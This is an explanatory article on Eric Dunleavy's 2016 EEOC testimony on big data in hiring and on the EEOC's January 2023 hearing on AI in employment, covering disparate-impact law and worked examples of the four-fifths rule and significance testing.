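# Eric Dunleavy's EEOC testimony on automated hiring, and the January 2023 hearing on AI in employment

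## Did Eric Dunleavy testify at the EEOC's January 2023 hearing?

Eric Dunleavy did not testify at the public hearing on artificial intelligence in employment that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) held on January 31, 2023, though people sometimes list Dunleavy among the witnesses. Dunleavy is an industrial-organizational (I/O) psychologist, who studies behavior at work, including how to build employment tests and check that they work. Dunleavy testified on October 13, 2016, at an EEOC meeting on "big data" in the workplace, meaning the use of very large amounts of information to make decisions about workers. The 2023 record mentions Dunleavy because one of the witnesses cited a book that Dunleavy co-edited.

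The EEOC is the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. Charlotte Burrows, its chair in 2023, said that year's hearing was meant to inform public debate about hiring software and to help the agency with its own work, from educating employers to bringing enforcement actions.

### The two witness lists

Dunleavy does not appear in *Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems* (2023), the EEOC's transcript of the whole hearing. Software produced the transcript and garbled many names (Commissioner Keith Sonderling becomes "Sunderland"), so a missing name alone would prove little. The number of witnesses is better evidence, because Sonderling referred in opening remarks to "the 12 Witnesses invited to testify today" and twelve people spoke, in three panels of four. One of them, Nancy Tippins, represented the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology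 (SIOP), the professional body for Dunleavy's field.

| Panel | Witness | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Computer scientist, Brown University |
| 1 | Pauline Kim | Law professor, Washington University in St. Louis |
| 1 | Jordan Crenshaw | Vice president, US Chamber of Commerce |
| 1 | ReNika Moore | Director, Racial Justice Program, American Civil Liberties Union |
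| 2 | Manish Raghavan | Assistant professor, Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| 2 | Nancy Tippins | I/O psychologist and consultant, for SIOP |
| 2 | Gary Friedman | Lawyer for employers, Weil, Gotshal & Manges |
| 2 | Adam Klein | Lawyer for workers, Outten & Golden |
| 3 | Matthew Scherer | Senior policy counsel, Center for Democracy & Technology |
| 3 | Heather Tinsley-Fix | Senior advisor, AARP, which represents older Americans |
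| 3 | Ifeoma Ajunwa | Law professor, University of North Carolina |
| 3 | Alex Engler | Fellow, Brookings Institution |

Burrows closed the hearing by inviting the witnesses and the public to send written comments over the next 15 days. Sending a comment would not have made someone a witness.

The 2016 list is shorter. Two days before that meeting, the EEOC (2016) announced seven confirmed panelists:

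- Kelly Trindel, the EEOC's own chief analyst for research
- Eric Dunleavy of DCI Consulting, on behalf of the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM)
- Michael Housman, a workforce scientist at hiQ Labs, a company that analyzed workforce data for employers
- Michal Kosinski, who taught organizational behavior at Stanford
- Marko Mrkonich, a lawyer at Littler Mendelson
- Ifeoma Ajunwa, then at the University of the District of Columbia School of Law
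- Kathleen Lundquist, an organizational psychologist and head of the firm APTMetrics

An announcement shows only who was due to speak. After the meeting, Dunleavy's employer, DCI Consulting, confirmed his testimony in a notice titled *DCI’s Dr. Eric Dunleavy Testified at EEOC on Behalf of SHRM*. Ajunwa is the only person on both lists, and told the commissioners in 2023 about testifying in 2016.

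A reader could reasonably confuse the two events and assume that Dunleavy testified in 2023. Burrows and Vice Chair Jocelyn Samuels both opened the 2023 hearing by recalling the 2016 meeting, and Samuels presented the newer hearing as a continuation of the same work. DCI Consulting's *EEOC Hearing on Employment Discrimination in AI*, by Dunleavy's colleagues Bre Timko and Dave Schmidt, covers the 2023 hearing but does not mention him. SHRM (2023) listed Dunleavy to present a session on AI hiring tools on February 28, four weeks after the hearing, with the EEOC's recent initiatives among the topics.

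*Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins*, a written statement for the 2023 hearing, cites "Morris & Dunleavy, 2017" to support her remark that most I/O psychologists use several methods to check whether a test screens out one group more than another. The reference is to *Adverse Impact Analysis*, a book Dunleavy edited with Scott B. Morris. Tippins left out the citation when she made the same point aloud, so people who only watched the hearing did not hear Dunleavy's name at that point.

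Dunleavy also has a less visible link to the statement. Tippins based most of it on SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, a set of professional standards. Dunleavy was one of eleven I/O psychologists on the committee that SIOP chose in 2016 to revise the *Principles*, and the revised edition appeared in 2018. Serving on that committee is not a reason to attribute Tippins's words to Dunleavy.

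### Who was missing in 2023

Two of the four commissioners objected to the 2023 witness list at the time, though not over Dunleavy. Sonderling complained that the panels at the EEOC's first formal hearing devoted to AI alone included no one who designs, builds or sells hiring software, and no employer that uses it. By Sonderling's count, two of the twelve witnesses spoke for employer organizations. Sonderling said that vendors were willing to explain their methods and ask where they needed help, but that the public would instead hear accusations against them "with no rebuttal". Sonderling also called for the EEOC to put any further action on AI through a public comment period, which it had not done for its previous guidance on the subject.

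Commissioner Andrea Lucas agreed, adding that if vendors contribute to the problem, as some witnesses believed, the agency has to deal with them directly to make progress. She returned to the point late in the afternoon, during a discussion of software designers who build age-related questions into application forms, and said she wished for "some users or developers here today".

The objection is right about who testified. The Center for Workplace Compliance's *EEOC Hearing Focuses On Risks In Using Artificial Intelligence In Employment Context* (2023), an employer group's note to its members, also recorded twelve witnesses and no AI developers. The note described the twelve as "academics and worker advocates", which is too sweeping, because Crenshaw spoke for the Chamber of Commerce and Friedman defends companies in employment suits.

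Sonderling went further and said that no witness had ever designed, built, marketed, sold, bought or had to implement a workplace AI program. That is harder to accept, because Venkatasubramanian confirmed under questioning from Samuels having worked with an AI vendor for a time, without describing the work. In Venkatasubramanian's experience, vendors tested only for what the EEOC's guidelines covered, for fear that further results might be used against them later. Raghavan, who had interviewed many of the data scientists who build these tools, reported the same habit. The commissioners therefore learned about vendors' behavior at second hand, with no vendor present to confirm or dispute it. The 2016 panel had included at least one person from a company in the business, Housman of hiQ Labs.

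### The law behind both meetings

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 was the legal background to the discussion in both 2016 and 2023. It bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and it covers both deliberate discrimination and some practices that nobody intended to be discriminatory. Claims about unintended discrimination matter most for hiring software. They can apply to any selection procedure, meaning any tool used to inform a decision such as hiring or promotion, from a written test to an algorithm that scores resumes.

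An example helps in following the three steps of such a case. Kim (2023), in *Testimony of Pauline Kim*, described a model that gives high ratings to applicants who are unlikely to leave the paid labor force. The model does not use sex as an input, but it will still screen out a disproportionate number of women of childbearing age, who are more likely to have had breaks in employment, even though they can do the job well.

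A rejected applicant who sues over this model begins by showing adverse impact, also called disparate impact, which means that a procedure that is neutral on its face selects one protected group at a substantially lower rate than others. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass or get hired. The four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb, flags adverse impact when one group's selection rate is under 80% of the highest group's rate. Burrows said at the hearing that employers and vendors had come to treat this rule as the whole of the law, and Kim replied that courts do not use it to decide who is liable.

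If the applicant succeeds, the burden shifts to the employer to show that the procedure is "job related and consistent with business necessity". Congress added that defense to the statute in 1991 without explaining it. Kim wrote that many people interpret it using the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal guidelines from 1978 that cover adverse impact, validation and records. Validation means gathering evidence that a procedure's scores support the employer's use of them, such as predicting job performance. In Kim's example, the employer would need evidence that the model's ratings are related to the work.

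AI causes the most trouble at this step. The Uniform Guidelines rest on 1970s industrial psychology, which did not have to deal with software that searches large datasets for patterns. Such software can find variables that predict an outcome very well but have no clear connection to the job. Some models are also so complex that the employer cannot explain a rejection, which makes it hard to argue that the reason was job-related.

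An employer that proves its selection procedure is job-related can still lose if the applicant shows that a less discriminatory alternative was available, meaning another procedure that serves the employer about equally well with less adverse impact. A paper test might have a handful of alternatives, whereas a developer building an algorithm could have chosen from what Kim called "potentially infinite" models for the same purpose. The law does not settle how an applicant can show that one of those models would have been better. Kim asked the EEOC for guidance on how far employers must search for such models themselves.

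### Dunleavy's training and practice

These legal steps fall within Dunleavy's professional expertise. The EEOC's *Eric M. Dunleavy, PhD* (2016), the biography posted for the 2016 meeting, lists the main areas of expertise as employee selection, validation research, adverse impact analysis and other statistical work on equal employment. Dunleavy studied psychology at St. Anselm College, then earned a master's degree (2002) and a doctorate (2004) in I/O psychology at the University of Houston, with a concentration in data analysis. Dunleavy has taught graduate courses, including one on the legal issues in employee selection, and co-wrote a column on legal matters for SIOP's periodical for seven years. SIOP gave Dunleavy an early-career award for professional practice in 2011 and a fellowship by election in 2015.

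Dunleavy joined DCI in 2007, after doing research on personnel selection and other social science topics for medical, educational and federal clients. At the time of the 2016 testimony, Dunleavy directed the firm's personnel selection and litigation support group. In September 2025, DCI Consulting's *Leadership Team* page listed Dunleavy as Vice President of Employment & Litigation Services, in charge of a group of I/O psychologists and labor economists. It described Dunleavy's latest work as research on bias audits of automated hiring tools, including AI-based assessments. The Sedona Conference's undated biography, *Dr. Eric Dunleavy*, gives the same job title and describes similar recent work.

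Both biographies list testimony before the EEOC in 2016 and none in 2023. The omission from DCI's page is some evidence that he didn't testify again, since a consulting firm would have every reason to advertise a second appearance, especially on the subject its vice president now works on. Dunleavy did not testify at the January 2023 hearing, but DCI's page also lists his service on a SIOP task force that discussed AI-based assessments with the EEOC and with the Labor Department office that polices discrimination by federal contractors.

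Much of Dunleavy's career has been on the employers' side. When DCI Consulting announced the hire, it said Dunleavy would work closely with corporate clients on pay equity, test validation, and support in government audits and lawsuits. Dunleavy also joined the staff of the Center for Corporate Equality, an employer association. It is less clear which side the litigation work falls on. Dunleavy has served as a consulting or testifying expert in matters under Title VII and other employment laws, and DCI Consulting's *LITIGATION SUPPORT* offers such experts to "parties" in discrimination cases without restricting the service to defendants.

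In 2016 Dunleavy testified to the EEOC for SHRM, whose members are the human resources staff who choose and run hiring procedures. SHRM had no witness at the 2023 hearing, although Burrows quoted one of its surveys, which found that nearly one in four medium-sized employers used automation or AI in hiring. Tippins spoke at that hearing for the psychologists who develop and validate tests, a profession Dunleavy also belongs to.

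## What did Dunleavy tell the EEOC in October 2016?

In *Written Testimony of Eric M. Dunleavy, PhD*, Dunleavy (2016) gave the commissioners a cautious overview of big data tools in human resources (HR), mainly in hiring. The main legal point was that existing discrimination law already seems to fit these tools. An algorithm that informs hiring decisions looks much like any other selection procedure, so employers and regulators can examine it as they would a written test. Dunleavy took no position on whether employers should use such tools and claimed no vested interest in the answer. At the time, there was little research on them and few legal precedents.

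### What big data tools are

Dunleavy began with a common three-part description of big data. There is a lot of it (volume), new information arrives constantly for immediate use (velocity), and it comes from several sources (variety). A big data tool typically combines such data with machine learning, which finds rules in existing data instead of following rules a person wrote.

The EEOC's own analyst, Kelly Trindel, put less weight on size. *Written Testimony of Kelly Trindel, PhD* (Trindel, 2016), given at the same meeting, defined "big" data by its sources and how employers use it. Employers were combining ordinary personnel records with data collected for purposes other than hiring, such as browsing history, sensor readings and consumer records.

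Some of the hiring tools Dunleavy described review only what applicants write in an application or resume. Others collect personal data from social media, score how applicants play a video game, or analyze recorded interviews for what applicants say, how they say it and how they look. He said employers could also use data on current staff to decide on promotion, placement or pay. He saw a practical reason to automate the first steps of hiring, since online recruiting produces more applicants than people can easily review.

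Employers were trying to predict how applicants would behave at work long before these tools existed. I/O psychologists have spent decades studying the use of biodata, which are facts about a person's work and life history, to predict outcomes such as performance, absenteeism and turnover. Comparing the new tools to biodata supports Dunleavy's later legal argument, because psychologists already know how to validate a biodata questionnaire. The comparison fits a resume screen better than a video interview, and it fits poorly with the "passively-recorded" information that Trindel described, such as an applicant's choice of web browser.

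### How many employers used them

Dunleavy said that little was known about how widely employers used these practices, but he cited a recent SHRM survey of 279 members. In it, 32% of HR professionals said their organization used big data to support HR. Organizations with more than 200 full-time employees were almost twice as likely to do so as smaller ones. Among organizations that did not use big data, the most common reason was a lack of knowledge and expertise (42%).

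The survey also asked who analyzed the data. 94% of respondents named the HR department, 23% named outside vendors and 16% named another department, so some must have given more than one answer. On method, 23% said they started with a specific business question, 9% said they mined the data with no question in mind, and the other 68% did some of each.

This is weak evidence about hiring algorithms. The survey covered only SHRM members, and "big data to support HR" could include forecasting staff numbers as well as scoring applicants. The figures on who analyzed the data and how are also shaky if only users answered those questions, because 32% of 279 is about 90 people. Dunleavy also cited a 2015 survey by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, in which 82% of organizations planned to start using big data in HR, or to use more of it, within three years. That figure measures intentions,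 and he suggested watching later surveys to see what changed.

### Where human judgment enters

Computer scoring might reduce the role of human judgment in hiring or even remove it. Dunleavy saw a possible benefit in this, because traditional forms of intentional discrimination could shrink along with it. But people had probably still made choices at four points while building the tool:

1. They chose the information that the tool would evaluate.
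2. They chose which work outcomes to predict and which of those mattered most.
3. They chose the method for combining the information into a prediction.
4. They decided whether the employer was interested in adverse impact and, if so, which groups to consider and how to handle the issue.

A hiring algorithm can accurately predict the outcome its designer chose and still favor the wrong people. Kim told the 2023 hearing (*Testimony of Pauline Kim*) that the most valuable qualities in an employee are often hard to measure, so a designer may settle for something easier, such as customer ratings or time on the job.

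Dunleavy's list leaves out the human judgment already in the data, which was the main concern in the testimony of Trindel, the EEOC analyst. An algorithm learns from records of past employees and from the decisions managers made about them, which makes it "a high-tech way of replicating past behavior". Trindel imagined a Silicon Valley company that wants to hire people who "fit the culture". If most of its staff are young, single, White or Asian-American men, the algorithm might learn to prefer people who stay late at night, value free dry cleaning over child-care benefits, and walk or bike to work. The company would then be likely to screen out women, older workers and candidates of other races, even if nobody there wanted that result.

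Dunleavy and Trindel also described the fourth choice differently. In Dunleavy's account, the employer decides whether adverse impact is of interest. Trindel said that employers are responsible for finding out whether a screen causes adverse impact, even if they buy it from a vendor. Dunleavy was describing how people build these tools and did not say that employers may ignore adverse impact, but Trindel's testimony would give an HR manager a clearer idea of the employer's duty.

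### Intentional discrimination and proxies

Dunleavy then turned to the law, starting with intentional discrimination, which could occur if someone built race, sex or another protected characteristic into the algorithm. If the algorithm leaves out group membership and the people who made the early choices did not directly consider it, he said, intentional discrimination by the algorithm "may not be an issue of concern".

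The claim has two conditions, so an employer cannot satisfy it just by deleting the column for race. However, the claim does not explicitly address proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a protected characteristic, as a zip code can for race. Kim argued in 2023 that an employer can discriminate intentionally without openly relying on race or sex, by using proxies that produce exactly the same effect. Kim called it "too simplistic" to assume that a model is free of intentional discrimination because it does not use protected characteristics.

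An employer that wants to avoid hiring Black applicants could tell its developer to favor certain zip codes, without including race in the algorithm. Dunleavy's second condition arguably covers this case, because the person who picked the zip codes was thinking about race, but the word "directly" makes this open to dispute. Outsiders would also find the condition hard to check, since they can't tell from a list of inputs why someone chose them.

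A proxy can also enter a model unintentionally. Trindel gave the example of an algorithm that finds a link between job success and how far an employee lives from work. Distance itself probably does not make anyone a worse employee, though a long commute might add stress or force someone to leave early. Selecting people by distance is still likely to affect racial groups differently. Dunleavy's claim about intent is correct in this case, because nobody meant to discriminate, but the applicants still lose out.

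Dunleavy's separate analysis of disparate impact partly fills this gap, because it does not depend on intent. An employer that compared selection rates could discover the harm from the distance variable even if nobody had recognized the variable as a proxy. Kim's objection therefore counts much less against the testimony as a whole than against the claim about intent alone.

Dunleavy may also have raised the issue of proxies in his spoken testimony. In the blog post *EEOC Hearing on Big Data*, his DCI colleagues Holland and Haimann (2016) wrote that he closed by noting questions about equal employment that people had yet to consider thoroughly. Their example was whether factors in an algorithm could be proxies for protected group membership, but it is unclear from the post whether Dunleavy gave that example or they added it. His written testimony does not contain the word "proxy".

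Kim also argued that employers need data on protected characteristics to check a model for unintended bias. This is compatible with Dunleavy's position, which was about leaving group membership out of the algorithm and did not suggest removing it from the employer's records. Employers would need such data to follow Dunleavy's advice to look for differences between groups. The federal rules on records may change, since the EEOC proposed in July 2026 to rescind its EEO-1 through EEO-6 data collections and revise recordkeeping duties, according to the EEOC's *Meeting of August 11, 2026* (2026).

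A harder problem arises when an employer finds adverse impact and wants to reduce it. Kim said that designers may need to use group data while they build the model, for instance by adding more examples from underrepresented groups or removing features that encode human bias. Dunleavy's reassurance would not cover these designers, because they would be considering group membership directly. He listed the handling of adverse impact among the human choices but did not say how far the law lets employers go. Kim thought this use of group data should be lawful because it does not make decisions about individual workers depend on race or sex, and asked the EEOC to say so.

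### Algorithms as selection procedures

Dunleavy said that big data tools seem to fit Title VII's usual three-step test for disparate impact and a "Uniform Guidelines style" of scrutiny. Some people had questioned whether the tools are selection procedures. In response, Dunleavy cited SIOP's definition, which depends on whether a tool is used in personnel decisions, and added that the Uniform Guidelines' definition is broader but generally consistent with it. He said that an algorithm employers use to make high-stakes decisions "would seem to be no different" from a traditional procedure in this respect.

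This argument depends on what employers use a tool for, not on the technology inside it. Its strength is that a vendor could not avoid scrutiny just by replacing a questionnaire with machine learning. The argument is less useful for software that acts before anyone applies. Kim pointed out in 2023 that algorithms on social media and job-matching sites influence which openings people learn about, and that it is unclear whether Title VII covers the companies running those sites as employment agencies.

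Marko Mrkonich, who was also on the 2016 panel, did not want to keep the traditional approach. Lotito, Schuman and Jackson (2016), in *Littler’s Marko Mrkonich Testifies at EEOC Meeting on Implications of Big Data*, reported that Mrkonich, a lawyer at their firm, warned against "rigid adherence to outdated legal tests and standards". Mrkonich wanted responsible developers to be free of guidelines whose assumptions no longer apply. Dunleavy's written testimony contains no such request, though one might have been expected from someone speaking for an organization of HR professionals.

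If an algorithm is a selection procedure, the Uniform Guidelines require an employer to validate it when it has adverse impact, as Lundquist (2016) reminded the commissioners in *Written Testimony of Kathleen K. Lundquist, PhD*. Dunleavy said only that traditional concepts of validation "may apply". Lundquist devoted most of the testimony to explaining why validation would be difficult.

Developers often start with a group such as a company's best performers and search for any data that predict who belongs to it. The resulting score correlates with success because they built it to. Lundquist therefore rejected the idea that the correlation is enough to validate the tool, and quoted a forthcoming article in which Kim called that reasoning "tautological". An employer may also need to understand why the correlation exists and what it says about a person's ability to do the job. In one of Lundquist's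 examples, an algorithm might give more credit for a grade point average between 2.0 and 2.9 than for one between 3.0 and 3.5. Someone would have to investigate that result before relying on it.

Lundquist also warned that correlations that pass a significance test are easy to find in a very large dataset, and that a model that works for current employees may predict less well for applicants or for a more diverse group. Lundquist recommended testing the model on new data and continuing to check it. These problems seem most likely when employers search data without a question in mind, which 77% of respondents in the SHRM survey did at least some of the time.

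### The complications

Dunleavy acknowledged that applying the traditional approach could be difficult, and listed four complications.

The first was that it may be hard to tell what a tool measures, because it combines so many inputs in such complex ways. Lundquist described one algorithm that could score more than 100,000 data points. The average candidate had results for only 500 of them, and any two candidates were unlikely to have the same 500, so the employer was in effect comparing people's scores on different tests.

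Dunleavy's second complication was that some algorithms keep changing, which makes it hard to isolate one procedure to study. Lundquist concluded that an employer must validate each version it uses to make decisions, but Dunleavy did not go that far. Holland and Haimann listed validating changing algorithms among the "tricky issues" DCI was working on, along with whether an employer could ever defend a tool if nobody knows what it measures.

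These two complications challenge Dunleavy's legal argument. The Uniform Guidelines work best when an employer can identify the procedure and knows what it measures. Calling an algorithm a selection procedure determines which questions an employer has to answer, but the employer may still be unable to answer them.

The remaining complications Dunleavy raised were confidentiality and privacy, and inputs that may on their face violate other laws, such as the Americans with Disabilities Act, the Family and Medical Leave Act, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and state pay laws. Trindel described a less obvious risk to people with disabilities. Research has linked patterns of social media use to mood disorders, so an algorithm that connects late-night posting with absenteeism could mark down an employee for a symptom of illness without using any medical information.

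### Dunleavy's advice to employers

Dunleavy ended by saying it "may be prudent" for employers to consider a tool's purpose, what it measures, what research supports its validation and use, and whether scores or outcomes differ between subgroups. Dunleavy had seen little empirical research on the validity and adverse impact of big data tools in hiring, but thought such research was feasible in some cases because the tools rely on data.

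Dunleavy had worked with some employers that considered these issues and then validated and adopted big data tools, and with others that decided against them. Dunleavy did not name the employers in the testimony, or say how many made each choice or why. The testimony does show that Dunleavy regarded rejecting a tool as a realistic result of the review. Dunleavy concluded that employers clearly could use big data in employment decisions, but that whether they should was a separate question.

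The advice did not include a monitoring schedule, a documentation standard, an outside audit or a new rule. Lundquist was more specific and recommended five practices:

- validating a model's accuracy over time and for different groups of employees
- conducting a job analysis, a systematic study of a job's tasks and the abilities they require
- checking that the data are accurate, fair and representative
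- training managers to interpret the results
- telling candidates how the employer uses their information

Trindel said employers should understand the products they buy. Where there is adverse impact, they should keep evidence of validity and consider whether another procedure would reduce that impact. Trindel also warned them not to simply "trust the math", because the people who build hiring algorithms may have come from marketing and know little about discrimination law. Neither Lundquist nor Trindel called for new regulation in their written statements, so Dunleavy was not unusual in that respect.

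Outside groups pressed the agency harder. Two weeks after the meeting, the Center for Democracy & Technology sent comments, *Big data and employment* (2016), urging the EEOC to scrutinize the technology. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 organizations, called big data "a civil and human rights issue" in its *EEOC Big Data Comments*.

### The commissioners' response

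The EEOC made a transcript of the 2016 meeting, which is listed under past events on its page *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Fairness Initiative*. Two law firms also published accounts of the discussion, and neither reports any exchange between Dunleavy and the commissioners.

Burrows, then a commissioner, suggested that big data might make employment decisions less subjective but that errors in the data or flawed assumptions could compound discrimination, according to *EEOC Convenes Meeting to Discuss Big Data Analytics* (2016). Jenny Yang, who chaired the agency in 2016, announced an internal working group on the subject, and Commissioner Chai Feldblum suggested the agency might hold more panels and help educate the public. Lotito and colleagues noted that the EEOC did not indicate any plans to issue guidance or take other action on employers' use of big data.

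## How should adverse impact be measured and monitored?

The four-fifths rule measures the gap between two groups' selection rates. A test of statistical significance estimates how easily chance could have produced that gap. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same tool. Tippins told the EEOC in 2023 that the four-fifths rule "may not be sufficient".

### Two tests that can disagree

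The figures below are invented. Each employer uses a tool to screen applicants from groups A and B.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) |
| Group B selected | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4,500 of 10,000 (45%) |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| z | 1.3 | 7.1 |
| Significant at the 5% level | No | Yes |

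The four-fifths rule takes one division:

ratio = lower selection rate ÷ higher selection rate

A common significance test, the z-test, divides the difference between the two rates by the variation that chance would normally produce:

z = (pA − pB) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/nA + 1/nB)]

Here pA and pB are the two selection rates, p is the rate for both groups combined, and nA and nB are the numbers of applicants. The calculations are:

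- Small employer: 0.20 ÷ √[0.40 × 0.60 × (1/20 + 1/20)] = 0.20 ÷ 0.155 ≈ 1.3
- Large employer: 0.05 ÷ √[0.475 × 0.525 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000)] = 0.05 ÷ 0.00706 ≈ 7.1

By convention, a z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 20% of the time if the tool treated both groups alike. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives 33%. An employer that tossed a coin for each of these 40 applicants would fail the rule about 46% of the time.

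The large employer passes the rule, although chance does not plausibly explain its gap. If each employer's tool had selected group B at group A's rate, 500 more people would have gone through at the large employer and four more at the small one.

Significance tests can also miss real bias when there are few applicants. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, a later law review article by Raghavan and Kim, two of the 2023 witnesses, compares two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. The gap is clearly more meaningful at the larger firm, but even there z is only about 1.6, and the firm would need roughly 145 applicants of each sex to reach significance at those rates.

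Courts have no fixed formula for measuring adverse impact. According to Raghavan and Kim, they consider both statistical significance and the size of the gap, and some also consider practical significance, meaning whether the gap is large enough to matter.

Psychologists who build employment tests also combine methods. In the passage that cites Dunleavy's book, Tippins listed the four-fifths rule, the binomial distribution, the chi-square test and Fisher's exact test, but did not say which to follow when the results conflict.

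Tippins noted that, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), employers whose applicants must pass several steps have had to analyze each step for adverse impact. An employer therefore can't ignore a resume screen that rejects most of group B just because the final hires look balanced.

### Why selective employers fail more easily

The four-fifths ratio also depends on the overall selection rate. Raghavan and Kim compare a process that hires 2% of White applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails with a ratio of 0.75, although its rates differ by only half a percentage point, while the second passes with a ratio of 0.81 and a gap of 17 points.

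The second result seems stranger when we look at rejections. That employer rejects Black applicants at 2.7 times the rate of White applicants (27% versus 10%). The authors don't claim to know which process is worse without knowing more about the job and the procedure, but they doubt that the more selective one is the greater threat to equal opportunity.

### Testing a model before anyone applies

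Federal agencies designed the four-fifths rule to evaluate selections an employer had already made. Raghavan's written testimony for the 2023 hearing concentrated on a newer practice, in which vendors and employers increasingly run the test on a model before they sell or use it. If the model fails, the developer can rebuild it and try again. Raghavan said the same criticisms apply to significance tests used this way.

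A developer at this stage has no real applicants to test, so it has to collect data on people who resemble them. Even an honest developer can misjudge who will apply, because applicant pools differ by region and occupation and change over time. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model with equal selection rates in New York City may not have them in Atlanta or Phoenix. A vendor therefore cannot truthfully say that a model passes in general.

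A less honest developer can choose test data that make a model pass. Suppose a model selects 100 of 200 men in a test dataset and 70 of 200 women. The rates are 50% and 35%, and the ratio of 0.70 fails. The developer then adds 100 well-qualified women, of whom the model selects 80. The rate for women rises to 150 of 300, or 50%, and the ratio to 1.0. The model has not changed, and real applicants will get the same treatment as before. Raghavan warned that rules requiring tests before deployment can encourage this. If the rules call for a significance test, a firm can also use a smaller dataset, in which a gap is harder to detect.

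One solution might be for a regulator to hold the test data. Raghavan thought this would be difficult because each model needs its own kind of input. A model that scores video interviews needs recorded interviews, and one that scores a questionnaire needs answers to that questionnaire. The regulator would have to collect new data for each firm or model, which might be prohibitively expensive.

The choice of cutoff matters as well. Many models give applicants a score between 0 and 1, and someone then decides how high a score is good enough. Suppose that there are 100 applicants in each group:

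| Cutoff | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | Passes |
| 0.75 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | Fails |

A vendor could report the first result accurately to an employer that interviews only people who score above 0.75. Other employers have no cutoff. They work down a ranked list until someone accepts the job, or give the scores to a recruiter who weighs them with other information. In those cases, a test at a single cutoff may not show what happens to applicants.

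Sometimes it is unclear who counts as an applicant. Raghavan and Kim describe software that searches a platform's profiles and recommends the ten best matches to a recruiter. Nobody has applied, so the comparison group could be everyone on the platform, people in the same industry, or only those with suitable qualifications. If the firm chooses the group, it can pick the one that makes its tool look best.

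### What selection rates leave out

A model can pass all these tests and still be useless, because selection rates do not measure whether it picked the right people. For example, a model that selects people at random will have roughly equal selection rates across groups, given enough applicants.

They also do not reveal differential validity, a difference between groups in how accurately a procedure predicts job performance. Imagine 100 men and 100 women, with 50 people in each group who would do the job well. A model selects 50 men, 40 of whom would do the job well, and 50 women, 25 of whom would. The selection rates are identical, but among women the model does no better than random selection and rejects half of the good candidates.

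Raghavan and Kim want developers to report accuracy for each group before deploying a model. They would also require a check on whether the same score corresponds to the same likelihood of good performance in different groups. If men who score 0.7 perform well much more often than women who score 0.7, the employer should know. In testimony on New York City's audit bill, Raghavan similarly asked the city to have auditors report differential validity.

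A developer can make these checks because its historical data include outcomes, such as whether people stayed for two years. After deployment, the employer will never learn how most rejected applicants would have performed. The best time to look for differential validity is therefore before the tool goes into use, even though the data are also easiest to manipulate then.

Gary Friedman, who defends employers, described an audit with some of these limits in written testimony for the hearing. Computer scientists at Northeastern University found that a hiring algorithm from the vendor Pymetrics satisfied the four-fifths rule. Their audit did not show that the tool was free of bias or that it chose the most qualified people. It compared men with women and racial groups with each other, so it could not detect bias specific to groups such as Black women or Asian men.

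### What the tests are good for

Raghavan and Kim do not want to abandon selection-rate tests. An employer can run these tests without knowing how applicants would have performed on the job, which makes them practical for checking a tool already in use.

Comparing selection rates can also expose a problem that accuracy tests miss. Suppose managers have always given women unfairly low performance reviews, and a developer trains a model to predict those reviews. The model may do very well on an accuracy test because it has learned the managers' bias. A comparison of selection rates doesn't use the reviews, so it could still reveal the gap between men and women.

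The tests can also push firms to look for better models. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but affect groups quite differently. A firm that expects someone to examine its selection rates has a reason to search for the model with the smallest gap between groups.

Psychologists are wary of requiring groups to have equal results. Tippins said that testing professionals have rejected equal outcomes as a definition of fairness, though an unequal outcome should prompt further investigation. She also cautioned that some methods of reducing group differences may be inappropriate if they adjust scores according to group membership. Raghavan and Kim also treat a gap as a reason to ask questions, but they put more emphasis on using those questions to expand opportunities.

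### Monitoring a tool in use

AI hiring tools need repeated testing. Kim told the commissioners that the tools may behave differently with actual applicants than with training data, which makes it "critical to audit their effects once deployed". Venkatasubramanian said that systems can also "drift" over time, especially if developers retrain them on new data. He wanted the EEOC to direct developers to assess disparities between groups, reduce them as far as possible, and then monitor the system regularly to see whether the improvements last. He also wanted the assessment results to be available for review.

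He also wanted developers to test how the software works with the people who use it. This matters when a recruiter can overrule a score, because the recruiter might remove a bias from the process or add one. An employer that monitors only the software would miss both effects.

The 2023 witnesses emphasized repeated checks more than Dunleavy had in 2016. Dunleavy's colleagues Timko and Schmidt also wrote in their account of the hearing that audits should happen regularly as algorithms acquire more data.

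This advice leaves open how often to check, which is a hard choice. If the small invented employer screened 20 people per group each week, it could fail the four-fifths rule in almost half of all weeks by chance alone. Combining several months of results would give a steadier figure, but if the vendor had updated the model during that time, the figure would mix results from several versions and could hide a bad one.

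Monitoring also cannot correct all of a model's mistakes. Kim explained that an employer does not hire the people its tool ranks lowest, so it never observes how they would have performed. A model that keeps learning from its own results may reinforce a false assumption about a group. Selection rates would show that the group was selected less often, but not that the assumption was false.

### The case for dropping the rule

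Two weeks after the hearing, the lawyers Christine Webber and Gerleman (2023) argued in *AI Bias Panel Shows EEOC Should Ditch Four-Fifths Rule* that the EEOC should abandon the four-fifths rule altogether. They started from Kim and Raghavan's criticism. Webber co-chairs the civil rights and employment practice at Cohen Milstein, a firm that represents workers. According to the firm's *EEOC Starts New Year Targeting AI Based Discrimination*, several panelists wanted the agency to reject the rule, and Burrows had prepared questions about it.

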